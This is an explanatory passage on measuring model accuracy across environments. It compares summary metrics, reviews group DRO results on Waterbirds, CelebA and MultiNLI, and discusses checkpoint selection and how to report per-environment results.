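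#### Is the gap term useful?

The study's standard of truth is itself a worst case, so it favours any measure that includes the worst error. The important comparison is therefore with the worst error alone. The researchers report it for three of the five datasets:

| Rank correlation with the true worst error | Worst error alone | Gap alone | Worst+gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-CMNIST | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
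| C-Cats&Dogs | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| L-CIFAR10 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The worst error alone does slightly better on the coloured digits, which have 12 settings. Worst+gap does better on the other two datasets, but each of those figures appears to come from a single setting. The researchers conclude that worst+gap is the most robust choice because it is never far behind the best of the three measures. This is reasonable, but it rests on only three artificial shortcuts, and there is no such comparison for PACS-corrupted or VLCS-corrupted.

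The average does poorly on the coloured digits partly because of the standard of truth it is judged against, and partly because most of the given environments come from a narrow range where colour helps. Even if the standard were average accuracy over all 101 environments, the digit model would be better, with 75% against the colour model's 50%. The study does not report how well either measure predicts average accuracy over the full set, which would have separated the two causes.

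Worst+gap fails the test of respecting improvement. It ranks B ahead of D because D's smallest error is lower, which makes its gap larger. If a model's smallest error falls by x points and its other errors stay the same, its score gets x/(K − 2) points worse.

The same property lets worst+gap detect a shortcut when there are few environments. In the three coloured environments from the first example, the colour model scores 20 + 10 = 30 and the digit model 25, so worst+gap ranks the digit model first. With four environments in the same range, the two models tie at 25, and with five or more the colour model comes first. The ranking changes because adding similar environments reduces the weight of the gap, even though they provide no new evidence about the shortcut.

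### The measures compared

The table gives each measure's results for the worked example, in percent or percentage points. Higher is better for every measure except the standard deviation and worst+gap.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Respects improvement? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.0 | 82.0 | 70.0 | 84.8 | Yes | High accuracies can offset a serious failure |
| Standard deviation | 13.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 6.7 | No | Ignores how accurate the model is |
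| Minimum | 58.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | Yes | Depends on one environment |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 71.0 | 80.6 | 70.0 | 78.1 | No, with more than two environments | Penalises unusually good results |
| Lower-tail mean, two worst | 73.5 | 80.5 | 70.0 | 80.5 | Yes | Depends on the choice of m |
| 40th percentile | 89.0 | 81.0 | 70.0 | 81.0 | Yes | Ignores how bad the results below it are |
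| Share of environments at 75% or above | 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes | Ignores the size of each shortfall |
| Worst+gap | 53.3 | 21.3 | 30.0 | 26.0 | No | Penalises a low smallest error |

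## Choosing and reporting models when the metrics disagree

Training a model for better worst-case accuracy may lower its average accuracy, and experiments can show whether this happens for a given method and dataset. A developer may also have to choose between trained models that the metrics rank differently, such as models A and D in the worked example. The choice depends on each model's accuracy in each environment, how often people will use the model there, and how serious its errors would be.

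### How group DRO works

Much of the evidence on what is lost by improving worst-case accuracy comes from comparing ERM with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) adapted group DRO, which other researchers had already proposed, to large neural networks.

Every training example needs a group label. If there are m groups and L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g, group DRO looks for the parameters θ that solve

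$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad \text{where } q_g \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1.$$

The weights q_g describe a possible mix of groups in future data. A weighted average is never higher than the largest value being averaged, so the worst possible mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore minimises the loss in the worst group.

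The training algorithm gives each group a weight and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, then an example from it, and calculate the model's loss ℓ on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce ℓ, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

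Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. After 20 examples from each group, the ratio of the weights is exp(0.1 × 20 × 1.0) = 7.4, so the group with the higher loss has a weight of 0.88. An earlier version of the algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, which was less stable.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. A model has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show a bird on its usual background. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

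With ordinary training settings, group DRO and ERM had the same worst-group test accuracy on CelebA, 41.1%. The networks had learned to classify almost every training image correctly, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and the group weights had little effect. On Waterbirds, group DRO did better than ERM in the worst group, but still reached only 76.9%.

The remedy was to stop the networks from memorising the training data, either by penalising large parameters much more strongly or by ending training early. On CelebA, the stronger penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% for group DRO but lowered it to 37.8% for ERM, so the penalty alone was not enough.

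Models also memorise small groups more easily, so test loss exceeds training loss by more in those groups. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g training examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the largest group. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

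The table gives their final comparison, in percent. It includes upweighting, a simpler method that samples every group equally often during training. MultiNLI is the sentence-pair dataset called MNLI in the first section.

| | ERM, average | Upweighting, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Upweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
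| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 3.5 and 2.0 points. Upweighting achieved most of this gain on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI its average and worst-group accuracy were both lower than ERM's. Sampling groups equally doesn't guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder to learn.

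The groups did not have to be exactly right. In another CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the gender label with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, producing 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was still 78.9%.

These results date from 2019, and the networks are small by current standards. They show that a large gain in worst-group accuracy can come with a drop of only a few points in average accuracy, but the size of the drop depends on how the average is calculated.

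### The cost depends on the weights

In the Waterbirds test set, half of the birds of each kind appear on the wrong background. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data when they calculated average accuracy, so birds on the wrong background counted for only 5% of the average. That average suits a developer who expects future images to resemble the training data.

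*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave every test image equal weight. It compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. The table shows results for four datasets, in percent.

| | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1 | 88.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| CelebA | 95.1 | 91.4 | 62.6 | 89.0 |
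| CivilComments | 85.4 | 81.8 | 63.7 | 70.6 |
| MultiNLI | 80.9 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 76.0 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO now has both the higher average and the higher minimum. On MultiNLI, the two averages are almost equal, and on the other two datasets group DRO's average is nearly four points lower. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends partly on the mix of groups in the test data. The hyperparameters in this table were chosen using worst-group accuracy on the test data, so the figures show the best each method can achieve.

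Methods with similar average accuracy can also differ widely in worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, MMD averaged 92.5%, with a worst-group accuracy of 24.4%. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network with ERM and then retrains its last layer on balanced data, averaged 91.9%, with a worst-group accuracy of 90.4%.

Yang and colleagues also ran the comparison without group labels, so the algorithms treated each class as a group. Worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets averaged 59.9% for ERM, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for DFR. The gains came mainly from datasets with spurious correlations or rare classes. When the test data contained attributes that were missing from the training data, the specialised algorithms did no better than ERM overall. On NICO++, for example, group DRO scored 31.1% and ERM 35.0%. A new hospital or camera is most like this case of missing attributes, so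 success on known groups is weak evidence of OOD generalisation.

#### Precision and calibration

Worst-group accuracy can also conflict with measures other than the average, such as precision, the share of a model's positive results that are correct. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on both the 1,000 healthy and the 100 sick patients in a test set. It correctly flags 90 sick patients but also flags 100 healthy ones, so its precision is only 47% even though its worst-group accuracy is 90%.

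Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in their worst class. On CelebA, about 76 of every 100 people whom ERM labelled blond were blond, compared with 63 for DFR. DFR's expected calibration error was also higher, at 8.9 points against ERM's 3.3.

They call this trade-off fundamental, but their results on Waterbirds show the opposite. DFR had higher worst-class precision than ERM (77.5% against 60.7%) and a lower calibration error (7.1 points against 12.9). By contrast, average accuracy on a test set with equal-sized groups rose consistently with worst-group accuracy.

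### Does the trade-off persist with pretrained models?

Most developers now start from a model already trained on a large general dataset. Better pretraining can raise average and worst-group accuracy together. Yang and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a common type of image network, after pretraining on 1.2 million, 14 million or 3.6 billion labelled images. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 51.2% to 69.9% and then 82.7%. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, it rose only from 40.4% to 48.7%, probably because the pretraining images had little in common with X-rays. A larger pretraining dataset also did not guarantee higher accuracy, since the same type of network scored 39.6% on Waterbirds after pretraining on 2.3 billion pairs of images and captions.

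*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) similarly reports that starting from pretrained weights improved overall performance without harming any subgroup, but did not consistently narrow the gaps between subgroups. In the same benchmark, carefully tuned ERM often did about as well as specialised methods.

Once a developer has chosen a pretrained model, favouring small groups in training can still reduce average accuracy. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) demonstrates this with CLIP, using a setting τ that controls how strongly training favours small groups. Average accuracy fell steadily as τ rose from 0 to 2 on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift (a set of cat and dog photographs). Worst-group accuracy was generally highest near τ = 1, so raising τ further lowered average accuracy, generally without improving the worst group.

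The loss in average accuracy can be very small, however. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), retraining only the last layer of a network gave about the same average accuracy as ERM on four datasets, while worst-group accuracy varied substantially with the settings. Only discarding data to balance the classes reduced average accuracy.

A better method can also improve both average and worst-group accuracy without large-scale pretraining. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a variant of group DRO that allows for uncertainty about the data within each group. In one test on the Adult income data, this variant had the highest average accuracy (71.5%) and worst-group accuracy (61.3%) of the methods compared.

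These results suggest that pretraining can improve accuracy in every group, but that users of a given pretrained model may still have to choose between average and worst-group accuracy. The CLIP model is much smaller than the largest models of 2026, so it's less certain that the same holds for them. Researchers continue to adapt group DRO to newer models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats prompts of different difficulty as groups, on the grounds that easy or common prompts can dominate the average loss. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) applies group DRO to models pretrained on tables of data, and estimates the groups instead of requiring labels for them.

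### Selecting a checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They later use validation data to choose a checkpoint and hyperparameters. The metric they use to choose can matter more than the training method.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven training methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They selected each method's hyperparameters and checkpoint by worst-group validation accuracy, then repeated the selection with average validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for three of the methods, averaged over the four datasets. Group subsampling discards training examples until every group is the same size as the smallest.

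| | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Switching from ERM to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points, but selecting the group DRO model by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered it by 15. Group DRO selected by average accuracy therefore had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM selected by worst-group accuracy. Across all seven methods, selecting by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points.

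Selecting by worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation data, which may not exist. Yang and colleagues looked for selection rules that need only class labels. For each training run, they compared the checkpoint that a rule selected with the one that had the highest worst-group test accuracy. The table gives the average drop in worst-group test accuracy, in percentage points, from using each rule.

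| Selection rule | All 12 datasets | CelebA | CheXpert | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy in the worst class | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Lowest standard deviation of the class accuracies | 5.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 29.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 10.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 7.1 |

Selecting models by an equally weighted average worked almost as well as selecting by the minimum. Selecting by overall accuracy, which pools all examples, worked much worse on datasets with a rare class, such as CheXpert. Much of the damage from selecting by "average accuracy" may therefore come from unequal class sizes rather than from averaging itself.

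Selecting checkpoints by standard deviation did especially badly on NICO++, probably because it favoured those that were equally poor in all 60 classes. The choice of rule hardly mattered on a few datasets, such as MetaShift, where selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 1.5 points and selecting by overall accuracy lost 1.9.

These rules measure accuracy by class rather than by environment. A developer with validation data from several environments can calculate the same statistics across environments, but may have very few examples from some of them. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues split the validation images of each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. They warn that selecting models by worst-group accuracy would probably be noisier if the validation set were as unbalanced as the training data.

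### Choosing between A and D

In the worked example, the pooled accuracy is 90.7% for model A and 88.6% for model D. If future cases have the same mix of environments as the test set, A makes 210 fewer errors in every 10,000 cases:

| | Cases | Errors by A | Errors by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 4,000 | 320 | 80 |
| Environment 2 | 3,000 | 270 | 510 |
| Environment 3 | 2,000 | 200 | 360 |
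| Environment 4 | 900 | 99 | 171 |
| Environment 5 | 100 | 42 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 931 | 1,141 |

The result changes if environment 5 becomes more common. Let w be its share of future cases, and suppose the other four environments keep the same proportions to one another. A's combined accuracy in those four is 91.0% and D's is 88.7%, a lead of 2.34 points for A before rounding. In environment 5, D leads by 22 points. The two models are equally accurate overall when

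$$2.34\,(1-w) = 22\,w, \qquad \text{which gives } w = \frac{2.34}{24.34} = 0.096.$$

D is therefore more accurate overall if environment 5 supplies more than about 9.6% of cases.

This figure is uncertain because only 100 examples come from environment 5. If the two models' errors there are independent, the 95% interval for D's lead is about 10 to 34 points, which puts the break-even share between 6% and 20%. A developer who expects environment 5 to supply 2% of cases can choose A, and one who expects 30% can choose D. At 10%, the data don't show which model will make fewer errors, so more test examples from environment 5 would help.

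The other proportions may also change. If w₁ and w₅ are the shares of environments 1 and 5, D is more accurate overall when

$$14\,w_1 + 30\,w_5 > 8.$$

This is because D leads by 6 points in environment 1 and 22 points in environment 5, but trails by 8 points in the others. If environment 5 supplies 1% of cases, D has the higher overall accuracy when environment 1 supplies more than 55%.

The choice between A and D also depends on how much harm errors do in each environment. With the test-set mix, A makes 232 fewer errors than D in environments 1 to 4 and 22 more in environment 5, so D is preferable if an error in environment 5 does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as an error elsewhere.

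#### When to use the average

A weighted average is the right criterion when the developer knows the future mix of environments and fewer errors in one environment can make up for more in another. For example, a retailer might use the model to sort product photographs and pay staff the same amount to correct each mistake. The retailer should then choose A, because it saves 210 corrections per 10,000 photographs.

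The weights should come from expected use, because A's lead depends on the test-set mix and D is ahead if every environment counts equally.

#### When to use the worst case

Developers have good reason to use the minimum when they don't know the future mix of environments. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. The proportions in the training data reflect which tests doctors ordered, and may change with clinical practice. Apart from sampling error, D is at least 80% accurate on any mix of the five tested environments, while A's accuracy could be as low as 58%.

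The minimum also makes sense when errors are so harmful that better results elsewhere cannot compensate for them, or when a developer has obligations to each site. D is then the better choice even if environment 5 has only 1% of the cases.

A developer who doesn't know the exact mix of environments may still know some limits on it. For example, if environment 5 will never supply more than 5% of cases and the others keep their proportions, model A is more accurate. A lower-tail mean can be a useful compromise when the developer knows only that no environment will exceed a certain share of cases.

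#### When neither is enough

A developer who always knows which environment a case comes from may not need to choose a single model. They could use D in environments 1 and 5 and A in the other three. With the test-set mix, this combination would be 93.3% accurate overall and at least 80% accurate in every environment. It would make fewer errors than A alone and have the same worst-case accuracy as D.

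Sometimes no available model is good enough. If a model must reach 85% accuracy in every environment, A fails in environment 5 and D fails in four of the five. The developer would then have to collect more data, restrict where the model is used, or have people check its results.

Neither statistic is enough to choose a model if people will use it in environments unlike the tested ones, or if the same shortcut works in all the tested environments. Both can also miss failures on a particular kind of example within an environment. OODSelect is designed to find such failures. If missing a disease is much worse than raising a false alarm, the developer should weight the two errors differently before comparing environments.

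### What a report should contain

A developer needs the accuracy for every environment to make these calculations. The table below shows how a report could present models A and D. The figures are percentages, and the ± values give 95% intervals for sampling error, calculated separately for each environment.

| | Test examples | Model A | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 4,000 | 92.0 ± 0.8 | 98.0 ± 0.4 |
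| Environment 2 | 3,000 | 91.0 ± 1.0 | 83.0 ± 1.3 |
| Environment 3 | 2,000 | 90.0 ± 1.3 | 82.0 ± 1.7 |
| Environment 4 | 900 | 89.0 ± 2.0 | 81.0 ± 2.6 |
| Environment 5 | 100 | 58.0 ± 9.7 | 80.0 ± 7.8 |
| Pooled accuracy | 10,000 | 90.7 ± 0.6 | 88.6 ± 0.6 |
| Average accuracy | | 84.0 ± 2.0 | 84.8 ± 1.7 |
| Lowest accuracy | | 58.0 | 80.0 |
| Standard deviation across environments (divisor K) | | 13.0 | 6.7 |

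The lowest accuracy needs its own interval, such as the Bonferroni interval described earlier. If a report also gives a standard deviation over training runs, it should put the two in separate, clearly labelled rows.

Any one of the summary figures would mislead a reader who saw nothing else:

- From pooled accuracy alone, A looks better by two points, and there is no sign that it misclassifies 42% of the cases in environment 5.
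- From average accuracy alone, the models look interchangeable, although their accuracies differ by at least six points in every environment.
- From the minimum alone, D looks far better than A, although A is eight points more accurate in environments 2, 3 and 4.
- From the standard deviation alone, D again looks better than A, but by the same measure model C, which is 70% accurate everywhere, is better than both.

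Recent papers vary in how much they report. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy as its main metric and also reports average accuracy. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) discusses three methods that make image models faster by discarding or merging parts of the image. The original tests of those methods measured overall accuracy but not worst-group accuracy, so a developer could not tell whether the extra speed reduced accuracy on small groups.

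A report should also specify which accuracy measure it uses. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a method that adjusts a model's decisions after training reduced worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points on average, but worst-group balanced accuracy by only 3.2. Balanced accuracy is the mean of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, so a model that labels every case negative scores only 50%.

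Researchers should also report how they selected the model, including which metric they used, whether it was computed on training environments, separate validation environments or the test environments, and how many settings they tried. If they left out methods or environments, they should say why. For example, the comparison on coloured digits in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* includes only methods with a worst-group accuracy above 70%. The paper states this rule, so readers know that the table leaves out methods that scored lower.

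The report should explain who chose the environments, when, and which ones they excluded. The minimum accuracy over five randomly chosen hospitals means something different from the minimum over the five that were easiest to test. If the developer drew the boundaries between environments after seeing the results, readers should treat the summary figures with much more caution.

#### Pretraining and the number of test environments

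A model's results in a "new" environment can depend heavily on its pretraining. Researchers often start with a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu and colleagues argue that this leaks information about test environments that resemble ImageNet.

When photographs were the test environment in PACS, retraining only the last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged, scored 97.7%, and fine-tuning the whole network on the training environments scored 97.4%. When sketches were the test environment, the scores were 45.9% and 77.1%. Fine-tuning the rest of the network on the other three styles therefore contributed little to the high accuracy on photographs. The average over PACS combines this result with the one for sketches, where fine-tuning made a large difference.

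On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer gave an average accuracy of 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for fine-tuning. With a network pretrained on unlabelled images, fine-tuning did better, averaging 57.3% compared with 43.4% for retraining the last layer. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the ImageNet labels caused much of the leakage. However, fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features, so a better result from retraining only the last layer does not prove that information leaked.

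They recommend comparing training algorithms on networks pretrained without labels or trained from scratch. They also recommend testing each trained model in several environments, as discussed in the first section. Across the four groups of environments they studied, testing each model in three environments instead of one reduced the gain from tuning on the test data by 35% to 79%.

When Yu and colleagues compared ten algorithms under both recommendations, some rankings changed a lot. RSC, which hides the features a network relies on most during training, rose from seventh to second. Fishr, which tries to make training behave similarly across environments, fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training, stayed first. Some of these changes mean little. Fishr, for example, was only 0.3 points behind ERM, which came sixth. Only the two largest datasets had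 enough environments to test each model in two environments, so the different pretraining probably caused most of the change.

Yu and colleagues accept that a developer who wants the most accurate model should use the strongest pretrained weights available. The problem is crediting the training algorithm with accuracy that came from pretraining. A report should therefore name the pretrained weights and describe what is known about their training data, so that readers can judge which test environments were new to the model.
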